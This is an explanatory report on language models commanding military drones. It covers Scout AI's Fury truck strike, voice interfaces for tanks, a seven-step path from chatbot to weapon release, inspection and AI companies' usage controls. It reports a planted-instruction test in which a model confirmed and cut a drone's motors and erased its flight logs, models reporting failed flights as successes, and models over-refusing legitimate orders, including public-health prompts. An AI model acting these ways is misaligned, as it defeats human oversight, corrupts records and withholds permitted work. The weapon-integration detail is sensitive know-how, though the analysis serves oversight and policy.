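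The layer also does not depend on any particular language model. DIU's announcement describes what the software has to achieve and does not mention language models. An entrant can use OpenAI's technology, its own model or several models for different jobs, and could presumably replace one if a better one came out or its developer objected to the work. This limits any single AI company's ability to block the work, and Google's withdrawal did not stop the contest. If OpenAI's model only translates orders, the contractor can use other software to coordinate the fleet and handle the targets.

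A layer that works with every vehicle is harder to test, however, because the same words can require different actions from different machines. To "hold position", a quadcopter hovers, a fixed-wing drone circles and a boat may have to run its motor against the current. All three use battery power that they must conserve under the sample order. The quadcopter could save power by landing, but the commander may have wanted it in the air to watch Line Bravo. An orchestrator that handles the order correctly with boats could get it wrong with quadcopters, even if its language model interprets the words the same way.

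## What has been demonstrated elsewhere, including with live weapons?

Language models have run an attack with a real explosive. In February 2026, the US start-up Scout AI released a video in which a commander gave an order in ordinary words, and a ground vehicle and several drones then found a truck and blew it up. The commander approved the plan in advance, but in its account the company does not say whether anyone also approved the detonation.

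Other companies have shown less dangerous uses. Primordial Labs is exploring its voice interface, Anura, for combat vehicles, and the British company BAE Systems has tested a drone controller that uses a language model. All three companies have shown their software working with real vehicles, but none appears to have published how often it fails.

### A truck in California

Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded Scout AI in 2024 to build AI for military vehicles. The company filmed a demonstration of its product, the Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, in Central California with real vehicles. It said that the demonstration was unscripted and that nobody steered the vehicles by hand (Scout AI, 2026). The product has the same name as the Pentagon's prize contest, which began a month before the video came out.

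Fury can be ordered, for example, to destroy a blue truck 500 meters east of an airfield and send confirmation. In the video, the commander states the aim on a screen. Fury writes a plan, waits for the commander's approval, and then gives each vehicle its own order. The ground vehicle drives to its position and releases the drones, which search for the truck. When one drone identifies it, Fury redirects the others and plans the next steps. One drone strikes the truck while another keeps watch, according to NextGen Defense, and the mission ends with a damage report.

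Accounts of the demonstration differ. NextGen Defense describes voice commands, while the technology site TechSpot reports that someone entered the command into the system. NextGen Defense also describes several ground vehicles, but Scout AI mentions only one. Finally, NextGen Defense describes Fury verifying the plan, whereas in Scout AI's account the commander approves it. The last difference matters most, because a program that checks its own plan is not an approval gate.

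### How Fury gives orders to unfamiliar vehicles

TechSpot reports that Fury uses a language model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is a rough measure of its size) to plan the mission. Smaller models of about 10 billion parameters run on the ground vehicle and the drones, and send commands to the manufacturer's driving or flight software, which is not modified.

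To connect a new drone, an engineer normally reads its manual and writes an adapter, a program that converts general tasks into that drone's own commands. Fury does this work itself. It reads the drone's documentation and its tool definitions, which list the commands the drone accepts, then writes instructions in JSON, a common text format that labels every value, using the labels for that drone. According to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, a commander could say "find the red vehicle" and Fury would work out how, including whether to send other drones ahead as scouts.

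This could save a lot of engineering, because a military could connect a newly bought drone without waiting for an adapter. But a model may misread a manual or interpret it differently the next time, whereas engineers can expect an adapter they have tested to keep behaving the same way. If the model mistakes how a drone measures altitude, for example, its instruction could pass a format check and still fly the drone into a hill. A cautious integrator could let the model write the adapter, have an engineer test it, and then stop the model from changing it. It is unclear from Scout AI's description whether the company does this.

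Fury also gives each vehicle its task in natural language, so the planning model interprets the commander's words, and the model aboard the drone then interprets the planning model's order. A detail can be lost at either stage. If the commander asks for the blue truck east of the airfield and the drone's order mentions only a blue truck, the drone may accept one parked to the west. The commander might not see the order sent to the drone.

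Flaherty, in *Swarm control*, describes Fury as a vision-language-action model. Such a model takes video of a robot's surroundings and a written instruction, and produces commands for the robot. Developers usually make one by training an existing image-and-text model further on robot data. Adcock describes a similar process at Scout AI, which retrains large general models for mission planning and perception to produce what he calls "a warfighter".

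According to New Atlas, Fury relies mainly on simple cameras rather than radar or laser sensors. Cameras are cheap and, unlike radar, don't emit a signal an enemy could detect. But they work less well in darkness or smoke, which would make it harder for the drone to tell one truck from another.

### What the commander approved

The commander approved the plan before the drones had found the truck, so the commander approved a description of a target and how to attack it. Software later decided which object fit the description. The table shows who made each decision, as far as public accounts explain it.

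| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| To destroy a truck of a certain description | The commander |
| Which vehicle does what | Fury proposed it and the commander approved |
| That this object is the truck | Software, using a drone's camera |
| How to change the plan once a drone had found the truck | Fury |
| To detonate the charge | Software, according to TechSpot; Scout AI's own account does not describe this step |
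| Whether the attack had succeeded | Software wrote the damage report |

Approving a description is nearly the same as approving the truck on an empty test range, but on a road with two blue trucks, the description could match either one. The commander's approval also doesn't settle what should happen if someone climbs into the truck after the drones have taken off, unless the plan covers that.

Scout AI said that Fury worked out the later steps autonomously "while keeping a human operator in the loop for supervision". This wording mixes two arrangements, because a person who only supervises is on the loop rather than in it. The commander was in the loop for the plan, but it is unclear whether anyone was for the strike.

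In an April statement carried by Intelligence Community News, the company described its demonstration differently, as "a fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission executed by AI agents". Both descriptions could be accurate if "fully autonomous" refers only to what happened after the commander approved the plan, but that would include the detonation.

TechSpot's secondhand account supports that reading. It reports that one drone received "computational clearance" to detonate a charge on impact, and that the system carried out the attack without human intervention in real time. Scout AI's announcement does not use the phrase "computational clearance," which could mean that an ordinary program checked that the drone was inside the approved area and that the approval had not expired. It could also mean that a model judged that the object in front of the camera was the right truck. A model can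 recognize a truck, which the program's check can't do, but it can also be wrong, while the program's check gives the same answer every time.

Scout AI lists "operational authorities" among the limits that Fury enforces, and these may include permission to strike. If so, the software that plans the attack also applies the rules for it. A separate program that the planning model cannot change, like the server in Ramos Silva and Burke's drone tests, would give stronger protection, and Fury may have one. Otis told reporters that the software works within defined rules of engagement but did not make clear what enforces them.

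Scout AI also does not say whether the commander saw the truck on video before the drone attacked or could have called the drone back. A commander usually has time to look at a picture of a parked truck before an attack, so lack of time is not a good reason to leave out a second approval. A base under attack by drones, by contrast, may have less than a minute to respond.

Jamming is a better reason, because a drone that must wait for a second approval can't attack once it loses contact. Scout AI advertises that Fury works with poor communications, but has not said publicly whether a drone that loses its link waits or attacks.

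### Contracts and funding

Scout AI announced a $100 million funding round on April 29, led by the venture firms Align Ventures and Draper Associates. The company then had 34 people and had booked $11 million in Pentagon contracts in its first year. According to the company's statement, that sum is the total for all its Pentagon contracts, though some press coverage presented it as a contract for Ox, Scout AI's vehicle orchestrator for C2 software. The statement lists Ox separately as a product the company had unveiled, and gives no price or buyer for it.

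The best-documented contract is for self-driving vehicles. In August 2025, the Army chose Scout AI and two competitors, Forterra and Overland AI, to make its light infantry vehicles drive themselves, according to John (2025), in *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*. The three agreements totaled about $15.5 million, or roughly $5 million each if divided evenly. Soldiers were due to evaluate the prototypes in May 2026. Scout AI (2025) called its share a major contract and said the Army might buy up to $150 million of units after the 16-month program. The Army has no obligation to do so.

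A fleet like the one in the video can use autonomous driving, but a contract for that technology is not an order for drones that attack trucks. Scout AI estimated that the strike system needed at least another year of development before deployment, TechSpot reported. The company held four Pentagon contracts at the time and was competing for another that involved controlling a swarm of drones. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, thinks the United States has to use AI in defense to remain competitive, but he said it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably and securely.

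### A voice interface for tanks

Anura, Primordial Labs' voice interface, is a narrower product than Fury. It works offline (Szondy, 2026, *If I could talk to the Main Battle Tank*), so a crew doesn't need a connection to a data center.

On October 7, 2026, Primordial Labs (2026) announced a "master teaming agreement" with General Dynamics Land Systems, which builds the Abrams tank. Companies generally use such agreements to set the terms on which they will work together, and signing one does not mean a customer has ordered anything. Szondy writes that the companies are set to integrate Anura into combat vehicles, but Singsit says only that they agreed to explore the technology. In *Cześć Abrams, rozwal wrogi czołg*, Łysoń (2026) names the candidates as the Abrams, the Stryker troop carrier and the XM30, a future infantry fighting vehicle.

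That headline is Polish for "Hi Abrams, smash the enemy tank". Spider's Web's *Abrams dostanie głos. Załoga będzie wydawać rozkazy dronom* (2026) describes more modest functions. A crew member could switch on the vehicle's sensors by voice or send a drone to carry out a task. Neither requires Anura to fire the tank's gun, but "a task" is broad, so what a crew could order also depends on which drones the Army connects.

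A tank is a sensible place for such an interface. The crew can see little with the hatches closed, and a drone could show them what is behind the next hill without anyone leaving their own controls to fly it. But speech is hard to recognize in a tank. Noise reduced accuracy in the published voice tests, and a tank crew talks constantly over headsets. The software would have to distinguish an order to "send the drone left" from the same words in a discussion about what to do next. Having the soldier hold down a button while giving an order would solve most of that problem.

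Anura has gone further with small drones. Roaten reported in *US Army to test UAS, UGV voice control through experimental units* that Army Special Forces soldiers could already control drones with it. Primordial Labs' chief executive, Lee Ritholtz, said at a media demonstration in Leesburg that the 10th Mountain Division and the 3rd Infantry Division would try it with three types of small drone over the following months. Exercises like these are a better test than a company's own video because the soldiers did not build the software and will phrase orders in ways its developers didn't expect.

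### A British trial and a Chinese benchmark

BAE Systems has built a drone control system that falls between Anura and Fury. An operator speaks or types an instruction, such as to search an area, and language models running on a computer in the field turn it into commands. Other models recognize objects in the video. If they detect a possible threat, the software alerts the operator and suggests an action. The operator can then ask for more detail, give the drone a different task or confirm the suggestion, according to BAE Systems' *How AI can help frontline drone operators* (2025).

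Here the person decides after the software has found something, so they can look at the actual object before agreeing. Scout AI's account leaves unclear whether its operator decides at that point too. How much this protects against mistakes depends on what the software suggests and how it presents the evidence. A suggestion to fly closer is easy to approve safely. BAE Systems has not described the system using a weapon, although the company wants to extend it to swarms that help armed forces "collect intelligence and deliver effect", which may include attacks.

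The company also restricts the model to functions that the vehicle has declared, such as take off, search, hover and land. The model must stay within bounds such as an assigned surveillance area, and it cannot access the vehicle's safety functions, including collision avoidance and geofencing (which stops the vehicle from crossing a virtual boundary). As with Lattice's task catalog, though, the list of functions alone would not stop the model from using a weapon that a drone had declared.

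BAE Systems went from concept to live trials in less than nine months, using several cheap commercial air and ground vehicles. It says the software can work with any language model and almost any vehicle that accepts commands from other programs, and that some components are open-source. The short schedule suggests that a capable engineering company no longer needs a large research program to connect a language model to drones. Making the connection reliable may take more work, and the company planned further testing before trying the controller on its own military vehicles.

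In China, Zhang and colleagues tested agents on the same problem in simulation and, unlike the companies, reported how often the agents failed. Their benchmark comes from a military university, but that does not show that the Chinese armed forces use the agents. One benchmark and one British trial are too little evidence to judge how far either country's military has progressed, let alone Ukraine's or Israel's.

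### How much one successful run shows

These projects are at different stages, and a polished video can make an early one look finished.

| Evidence | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Zhang and colleagues' simulated test | How often an agent passed under known conditions |
| Company video | Fury's attack on the truck | That the system worked at least once |
| Company trials | BAE Systems' drone controller | That it worked with several real vehicles |
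| Use by soldiers | Anura with small drones | That people outside the company can operate it |
| Business agreement | Anura in combat vehicles | That two companies are interested |

A tender or development contract belongs near the bottom of the table because it shows what a military wants, not what it has. A system counts as fielded only when ordinary units use it in their regular work. The Special Forces demonstration comes closest, but it isn't evidence of routine use. None of the projects has shown a language model directing weapons in regular service.

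Viewers who see one successful demonstration, but don't know how many times the company tried, can't distinguish a system that almost always works from one that usually fails. If a system completes its mission only one time in five and its developers film ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, and they can publish that one. Nothing suggests that Scout AI selected its footage this way.

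Good evidence requires many more runs. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time, its developers would need 299 successes in a row, because a system that fails exactly 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing that (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). The drone could stop just short of the target or carry no explosive, and the runs would still test the order, the plan, the search and the choice of target.

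Scout AI probably has some of the necessary data. Flaherty reports that its engineers review field tests with a tool that synchronizes their spoken notes with the video and vehicle data. The company could presumably use those records to count how many missions it attempted and how often a person had to step in. The Pentagon's contest might allow a fairer comparison between companies, but Newsroom America reported that the results will become public only when the contest ends.

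The New Atlas article ends with a half-joking worry that such drones might invent plans detached from reality and carry them out despite their commander's orders to stop. The models in Ramos Silva and Burke's tests did often report failed flights as successes. Fury's missions also end with a report from the software, so anyone counting its successes would need to inspect the truck as well as read the report.

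A single failure rate would still combine failures with very different consequences. A drone that can't find the truck and flies home has failed, and so has a drone that destroys the wrong truck. If a company reported 95 successes in 100 runs, a commander would need to know which kind of failure each of the other five was.

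## How many steps lie between a general chatbot and weapon release?

Seven steps separate a general chatbot, which only produces text, from weapon release. Someone has to give the model a tool for writing tasks, live sensor data, credentials to send the tasks, and a vehicle that accepts them. The vehicle then has to carry a weapon and accept tasks that have a physical effect. A person or a preset rule has to authorize the action, and the weapon has to meet its own arming and safety conditions. This count is the reference's own analysis, and others could reasonably split or merge some steps.

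None of the seven steps requires changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The first four are common in civilian drone work.

| What is added | Who supplies it | Do civilian drone users take this step? | Who could refuse | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A tool for writing tasks | An integrator or an open-source project | Yes | The model's developer or the integrator; the model may also decline an order | The list of tools and a record of each call |
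| 2. Live sensor data | The owner of the drones, sensors or shared map | Yes | The owner of the data | Records of who can read which data |
| 3. Credentials to send tasks | The administrator of the command software | Yes | The administrator | Accounts and their permissions |
| 4. A vehicle that accepts the tasks | The manufacturer or an integrator | Yes | The manufacturer or the vehicle's owner | The vehicle's task catalog and status reports |
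| 5. An armed vehicle with a task type that has a physical effect | A weapons maker and an integrator | Not with weapons, though some drones spray crops or drop parcels | The weapons maker, the integrator or the military buyer | Task definitions, purchase records and the weapon itself |
| 6. Authorization | An operator, or a commander who sets a rule in advance | For flights, not for weapons | The person whose consent is needed, or whoever sets the rule | Approval records and rule settings |
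| 7. The weapon's own arming and safety conditions | The weapon's maker | No | The maker, or the crew that prepares the weapon | Design, test and maintenance records |

### What the count shows

One civilian project, Ramos Silva and Burke's open-source drone server, can supply the first four steps. It gives a model its tools, passes on the aircraft's position and condition, and connects to two autopilots that together fly more than a million vehicles. It also limits what each user's program may do, so a program with permission only to read flight data can't send commands. For a hobby drone, the credentials may be little more than a Wi-Fi connection.

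The same project is good evidence that the weights don't need to change. Models from eleven families flew aircraft through the server, and neither the server nor the control loop contains model-specific code. To switch to another company's model, the researchers only changed an adapter that converts the list of tools to that company's format.

Developers may still have good reasons to retrain a model. Ramos Silva and Burke ran three small models on a laptop, and each failed at least six of eight missions. A military that wants a small model that works offline might therefore have to train one for the job. Offline use and customization are among the reasons the US military and its contractors are interested in OpenAI's open-weight models, according to CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025).

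A general chatbot may also refuse military orders. Defense One (2026) reported that AI agents derived from the best-known language models rejected about 98% of orders from military commanders in one study. An army would have to retrain such a model, choose another or get a version from the developer that accepts these orders. But whether a model refuses depends on the information it has. An order to film a truck looks much the same whether it comes from a surveyor or a soldier, and the model may not be told what else the drone carries.

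The seven steps don't have to happen in order, and a military that already has armed drones on a command network has fewer left to take. It has the sensor data, the vehicles, the weapons and some procedure for authorizing attacks. To bring a language model into that network, an integrator takes two steps, adding a tool and adding credentials, but must also decide whether the existing procedure is good enough for orders a model writes. Lattice already connects sensors and weapons in this way, though Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, finds no public evidence that a language-model agent runs at its center.

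Someone can also add a step downstream of a working model without changing the model, for example by registering another device in a system like *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*. That system presented the device that watered the field to the model as an entry with an action it could call, and software could describe a far more dangerous device in the same format.

The fourth and fifth steps are harder to separate with a one-way attack drone, which explodes when it hits something. "Fly to the truck" is a movement order for a camera drone, but it may be an attack order for a one-way drone, even if nobody has defined a task called "strike".

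The authorization step adds protection only if the consent comes from outside the model. In one test, Ramos Silva and Burke planted an instruction to cut the motors of a simulated drone. One model, Grok 4.20 with its reasoning switched off, returned the server's one-time confirmation code and cut the motors in all ten trials. The drone was on the ground each time, but the test shows that a model that has accepted a bad instruction can also confirm it.

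### Three cases

Counting the steps distinguishes systems that can look alike in a news report. The table gives the count for a civilian survey drone, OpenAI's reported role in the Pentagon's contest, and Scout AI's Fury demonstration, in which a drone blew up a truck.

| Step | Civilian survey drone | OpenAI's reported role | Fury demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-writing tool | Yes | Yes, for translating orders | Yes |
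| Live sensor data | Yes | Not public | Yes |
| Credentials to send tasks | Yes | Not public | Yes |
| Vehicle that accepts tasks | Yes | From other companies | Yes |
| Armed vehicle and task type | No | From others, if the contest gets that far | Yes |
| Authorization | For the flight only | From others | The commander approved the plan; any later approval is not public |
| Arming and safety conditions | None needed | From others | Not described, but the charge went off |

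A survey drone system is four steps along the seven-step path from a general chatbot to weapon release. In Ramos Silva and Burke's survey mission, a typical example, the model sends a simulated drone around sixteen points and then lands it. The remaining three steps concern the vehicle, the weapon and the people in charge of them, and would not require the model to learn anything new.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, OpenAI's technology would handle only one step, translating orders. Its partners in the contest can supply much of the rest. Janes describes a demonstration in which operators directed swarms of drones using software from the British arm of Applied Intuition, one of those partners. One type of drone has a range of about 80 kilometers and is designed for both strike and reconnaissance. Nothing in the account suggests that an OpenAI model was involved, but it shows that Applied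 Intuition already works on the later steps.

If the contest's later phases include attacks, a finished system could contain all seven steps even though OpenAI supplied only one of them.

It would help to know whether OpenAI's model receives live sensor data. Without it, the model can turn "the truck by the bridge" into a structured request, but another program has to work out which truck that is. If the model receives the data through the shared map, it could identify the truck itself and write the truck's identifier into the task. Both designs could be called "translation", but in the second the model chooses the object the drones will go to.

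A real charge exploded, so Fury completed all seven steps, though authorization is the least certain of them. Scout AI also doesn't say who supplied the charge or describe its own safety conditions.

The survey drone and Fury share the first four steps. A headline such as "AI model controls drone" would fit both, as well as OpenAI's role, so it leaves out almost everything a reader needs to judge the danger.

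### Is seven a short distance?

People who consider the distance short argue that standard interfaces already provide most of the connections. The two autopilots that Ramos Silva and Burke used accept the same command format, and a growing number of AI applications can use any tool described through the Model Context Protocol. The researchers started with a modified copy of an open-source server, and AI coding agents did much of the building under their direction. On the military side, Fury can connect to a new vehicle without a hand-written adapter.

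Others reply that the connections are the easy part. According to DroneDJ (2026), battlefields are full of electronic interference and bandwidth is limited, so each drone in a swarm needs considerable computing power of its own and has to work semi-independently. The system also needs testing. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings warns that relying on simulation alone could lead to catastrophic oversights and calls for physical test ranges and standard evaluation methods.

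The civilian drone server shows how quickly this work grows. Ramos Silva and Burke wrote 937 tests of single functions, 116 of the server with a simulated autopilot and 29 of attack or misuse. The tests found faults in the safety software itself, including an altitude check that could have hidden a breach of the drone's permitted area. Ramos Silva and Burke also kept the whole system on a private encrypted network and scanned it from outside for openings, but acknowledge that one compromised computer inside the network would defeat this protection.

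The server is still a research prototype. It has not been through the formal safety assessment that aviation standards require, and in Europe a small drone would normally need a risk assessment of the planned operation before it flew outside a cage. No published aviation standard yet covers how to assure AI. Draft guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which regulates civil aviation, would allow a general-purpose language model only at the lowest level of safety assurance that carries any requirements. The model also must not be able to contribute to anything worse than a slight loss of safety, and releasing a weapon at the wrong target would be far worse than that.

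Both sides can be right because they measure different things. The seven steps must exist for a weapon to be released even once, while testing and certification show whether it will be released only when it should be. Changing the model in Ramos Silva and Burke's system requires one adapter, but their main comparison of eleven models took 880 simulated flights. Even then, five flights per mission were too few to test whether the differences between models were statistically significant.

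It can also be hard to tell which part failed. The researchers repeated 49 failed trials after fixing a fault in their server. The drone passed 22 of them and failed 20 again, and the other seven produced no valid result. Someone who saw only the first round might have blamed the models for all 49 failures.

Testing is therefore better treated as part of every step than as an eighth step. A new model, vehicle or type of task can invalidate earlier test results, even for parts that haven't changed. Standard interfaces make this worse in one respect, because they make parts so easy to swap that new combinations can appear faster than anyone can test them.

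Whether the effort slows anyone down depends on who is building the system. The system can work without a certificate, but armies and aviation authorities insist on one because they care about what happens when it goes wrong. An army that must not hit its own troops or a passing ambulance has a long way to go from chatbot to weapon release. The distance is much shorter for a group that doesn't mind if half its attacks fail or hit the wrong thing, and may be for an army that is losing a war. The Fury demonstration falls between these cases, because every step was in place on the day but the system was still in development.

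### Is a translator part of the weapon?

Suppose a model only turns a commander's speech into tasks, some of which are orders to attack. One can argue that the model is not part of the weapon, because the commander chooses the target, other software plans the route, someone else authorizes the attack and a drone carries it out. The weapon would work just as well if the commander used a menu. Similarly, few people would call a radio part of a missile just because an officer used it to order the launch.

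A company that supplies only the translator can also fairly claim to have less control than the other suppliers, because it doesn't choose the vehicle, the explosive or the rules for using them. If every supplier of a general tool counted as a weapons maker, the term would also cover the makers of maps, batteries and operating systems, and would no longer help anyone decide which suppliers need special rules.

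But a language model, unlike a radio, chooses among possible meanings and writes the result as a clean, valid order. A radio may garble the officer's words, but garbled speech usually sounds garbled, while an order that a model has misinterpreted can look correct. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) states that "a waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction," whereas a system built on AI agents can. The refusals that Defense One reported also suggest that models interpret orders, since a radio never declines to transmit an order because of its content.

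The argument that a language model translating commands is part of the weapon starts from what its errors could cause. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, warns that a model that turns spoken commands into plans for weapons might misinterpret the commander's intent. The weapon could then harm people and objects that the laws of war protect, or escalate a conflict by entering enemy territory it was meant to avoid.

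Some of these mistakes are hard to see even on a good screen. Suppose a commander says, "Hit the launcher by the mill once the ambulance has left," and the model writes a task to strike the launcher but leaves out the condition. The screen shows a ring around the correct launcher, and the commander approves. To catch the omission, the operator would need to see the timing and any conditions the software will apply, as well as the target.

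In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) calls for governments and other organizations to prohibit using generative AI to "control, direct, guide or govern" any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations (false statements). Her moratorium would probably cover a translator that writes attack orders, since it directs a weapon in the ordinary sense of the word, but not a model that summarizes the weather for the same commander.

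Davidovic writes mainly about models that combine and select battlefield data, not models that only translate. She argues that language-model agents take over interpreting information and deciding what to do next, which people used to do. An agent also breaks a commander's aim into smaller goals and changes them as the situation changes. The commander's judgment may then explain very little about why a particular object was hit.

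Davidovic compares a commander who approves a target based on data that an agent selected to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer's evidence. The officer tells the prosecutor that a suspect was seen near a murder and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor decides to bring charges, but the main reason an innocent person faces trial is the officer's choice of evidence. Davidovic uses this comparison to answer the objection that a person still makes the final decision.

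The comparison is persuasive about selected evidence, but its reasoning may apply too broadly. Commanders have always relied on analysts, scouts and radar software to decide what reaches them, and few people think this made their decisions empty. Davidovic could reply that a commander can question an analyst and a military can hold the analyst responsible. A language model can also generate explanations of its choices when questioned, but these may not match how it actually made them, and nobody can punish it.

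Davidovic's argument is weaker against a model that only translates orders into tasks. If the commander points to a truck on live video, the model writes a task for that truck, and the commander checks the whole task, then the commander's own judgment explains why the truck is the target. The argument gets stronger as orders get vaguer. Given the order "deal with the vehicles around the mill", the model has to decide which vehicles count, what "deal with" means and which vehicle to approach first. These are the decisions Davidovic is worried about, even if the model is still called a translator.

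Putting a person in the chain does not fully solve this if the model decides when to consult them. Davidovic points out that even when developers write fixed rules for when an agent must consult a human, the agent may have to interpret them. If the rule is to consult someone "when the target is uncertain", a model that misidentifies a target with high confidence will not do so. She recommends that some parts of the controlling software work without a language model's interpretation. A rule that every attack task needs a person's approval meets that standard, because ordinary software can check the task type.

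The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is who chose to attack, and the translator's supplier has a good case that the translator didn't. The other is which parts engineers have to test before they trust the weapon. Those parts should include the translator whenever a plausible mistake by it could change the target, time or conditions of an attack. An independent check of the complete order would reduce the risk, but engineers would have to test that check too. A translator that can send tasks only to unarmed camera drones doesn't meet this condition, even if the same model writes attack orders for another customer.

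A model can therefore become part of a weapon without any change to the model itself. This happens when an administrator gives it access to an armed drone, and lasts until an administrator removes that access.

### What could an outside inspector see?

One organization may use drones to survey farms and another to attack vehicles, yet both may command them through the same language model, with the same map software, autopilot and format for tool calls. An inspector who examined the model's files would learn very little, unless someone had retrained the model for military work and kept the records.

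Language models are difficult for arms control, which has mostly dealt with countable objects. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* describes AI as a "system enabler" that is easy to apply to civilian or military technology and hard to contain. Civilian developers also don't design their products with military uses in mind, which makes it harder for arms control experts to anticipate misuse.

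The differences are in what surrounds the model. The table lists four places to look and the main weakness of each.

| Where to look | Civilian survey company | Military attack unit | How it could be hidden or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Access to the company's own drones | Access to armed vehicles or permission to create attack tasks | An administrator can change permissions before and after a visit |
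| Task types | Fly, film, map, land | Also strike or release | A harmless name can cover a harmful task |
| Connected effectors | None, or a sprayer or parcel release | Weapons or jammers | The owner can remove or disconnect them, or keep them elsewhere |
| Logs | Surveys and test flights | Also engagements and approvals | Someone can delete entries or send orders by another route |

Credentials are probably the most informative of the software records, because they show what the model can do and not just what it has done so far. They are also the easiest to change. An administrator may need only a minute to widen an account's permissions, and the model's behavior on ordinary survey flights would not reveal the change. An inspector would therefore want the history of the permissions as well as the current list.

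In a system such as Lattice, developers who define their own tasks publish the definitions to a shared registry, as Anduril's *Create a task* explains, so an inspector with access could read which fields each task contains. A task with fields for a target and a type of munition would be strong evidence of a weapon. A task called "release payload" would be much weaker evidence, since delivery drones need one too. A one-way attack drone might have only movement orders in the registry.

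**Effectors**, when present, are the hardest of the four to disguise, because a warhead is a physical object that a survey company has no use for. But weapons and drones can be stored separately. An inspector might find a hundred camera drones and no explosives, and could not tell from the software whether someone planned to arm the drones later.

Logs can show what the system has done. According to Anduril's *Task*, Lattice's record of who created a task does not change afterward, and a version number goes up whenever someone changes the task's definition. An inspector could therefore see that a task had changed and ask for the earlier versions.

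The log may still be incomplete. According to Anduril's reference guide, Lattice has a setting for tasks that another system carries out, which makes Lattice store the task but not start it. This lets users see orders from several systems in one place, but an inspector would have to check the other system to learn what happened next. In Ramos Silva and Burke's design, the log can miss the orders themselves, because a second program can command the drone directly without going through the server that keeps the record.

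A model can destroy evidence even when no one intends to hide it. In six of the ten trials in which Grok 4.20 obeyed the planted instruction, it also erased the simulated drone's flight logs. The researchers could still reconstruct events from their separate recorder.

An approval gate is weak evidence of whether an interface is civilian or military. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026) recommends that designers work out with users which actions need explicit authorization and what evidence the system must show first. That is sensible advice for any work in which a drone could hurt someone, and a well-run rescue service may have more approval steps than a badly run military unit.

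Few parties can see the whole system. A company that runs the model in its data center can read the orders that pass through it, but may not know what the drones carry. The administrator of the command software can see the accounts and task types. Someone standing at the airfield can see the weapon but not who can command it. If the model runs offline on the customer's computer, its developer sees none of this. Military users also have strong reasons to keep permissions and logs secret, since an enemy could use them to work out how a unit fights.

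A single visit is a weak check. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* also calls for limits that experts can adjust quickly, which helps when conditions change during an operation. But an inspector would then learn only what the limits were at the time of the visit. A continuous record of permissions, task types and connected devices would be more useful, provided that someone other than the operator holds a copy.

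## What do AI companies' rules and technical controls stop?

A company that runs its own model can cut off a customer who connects it to a gun, as OpenAI did in January 2025. It has much less power over a military that holds a contract, runs the model on its own computers or can switch to another supplier. In 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to allow two uses of its model, and by September it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models. The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it or stop them.

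### Six kinds of control

| Control | How it works | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Every customer accepts the same rules | Customers who don't want to lose access | The provider has to find out about a violation |
| Contract terms | The provider negotiates limits with one customer | Uses that both sides agreed to exclude | The wording may leave exceptions |
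| Refusals | Training teaches the model to decline some requests | Requests that look harmful | The model may not know what its answer will be used for |
| Classifiers | Separate programs check the model's inputs and outputs | Known patterns of misuse | They see only what passes through the model |
| Account closure | The provider ends a customer's access | Further use of that service | The customer can switch to another model |
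| Choice of where the model runs | The provider keeps the model in a data center or lets it run elsewhere | Use without a connection | A distant model can still send orders to a machine |

Few deployments have all six. The commercial version of Anthropic's Claude combines training, a usage policy and safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. But the military has used a separate version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a monitoring program in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't block anything. Anthropic also can't read the military's prompts or shut down a model it has delivered. Anthropic's limits on military use therefore depended on the contract and on what the model refused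 to do.

Refusals can hinder legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Models can also fail to refuse dangerous requests, because the text they receive may not indicate that a vehicle carries explosives. A classifier that checks the same text would miss this too.

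A missing software connection can be more effective than a rule, because a chatbot that other software can't access can describe a drone mission but can't send the drone anywhere. In September 2026, an official complained in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, gave other software no access to its models, so the official couldn't build agents. This barrier probably won't last, since the Pentagon's AI office was already training sailors in July to build agents.

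### A rifle that took spoken orders

In January 2025, a video spread online of an engineer, known as STS 3D, using OpenAI's voice service to interpret his spoken orders to a motorized rifle. He told ChatGPT that they were under attack from the front left and front right and that it should "respond accordingly". The rifle then aimed at the nearby walls and fired what appeared to be blanks, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*.

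OpenAI told him to stop and cut off his access. Its policies banned customers from using its models to build or operate weapons, and from automating some systems that could endanger people. A spokesperson said the company had "proactively identified" the violation before Futurism asked about it.

It is unclear how OpenAI found the developer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that the company had viewed his video, which was already popular. If the video alerted OpenAI, a builder who had not publicized his project might have gone unnoticed. Detection through the company's own monitoring would be better evidence that policing accounts works, but OpenAI still acted only after the rifle had fired.

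Closing the account cut off the engineer's access to the language model, but the engineer still had the rifle, its motors and the software that moved them. Gizmodo points out that open-source models could do the same job, and Ramos Silva and Burke needed only a new adapter to change the model in their drone server. Account closure is a stronger threat to a company whose staff use the same provider for all their work than to a hobbyist with one project.

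### What OpenAI's agreement allows

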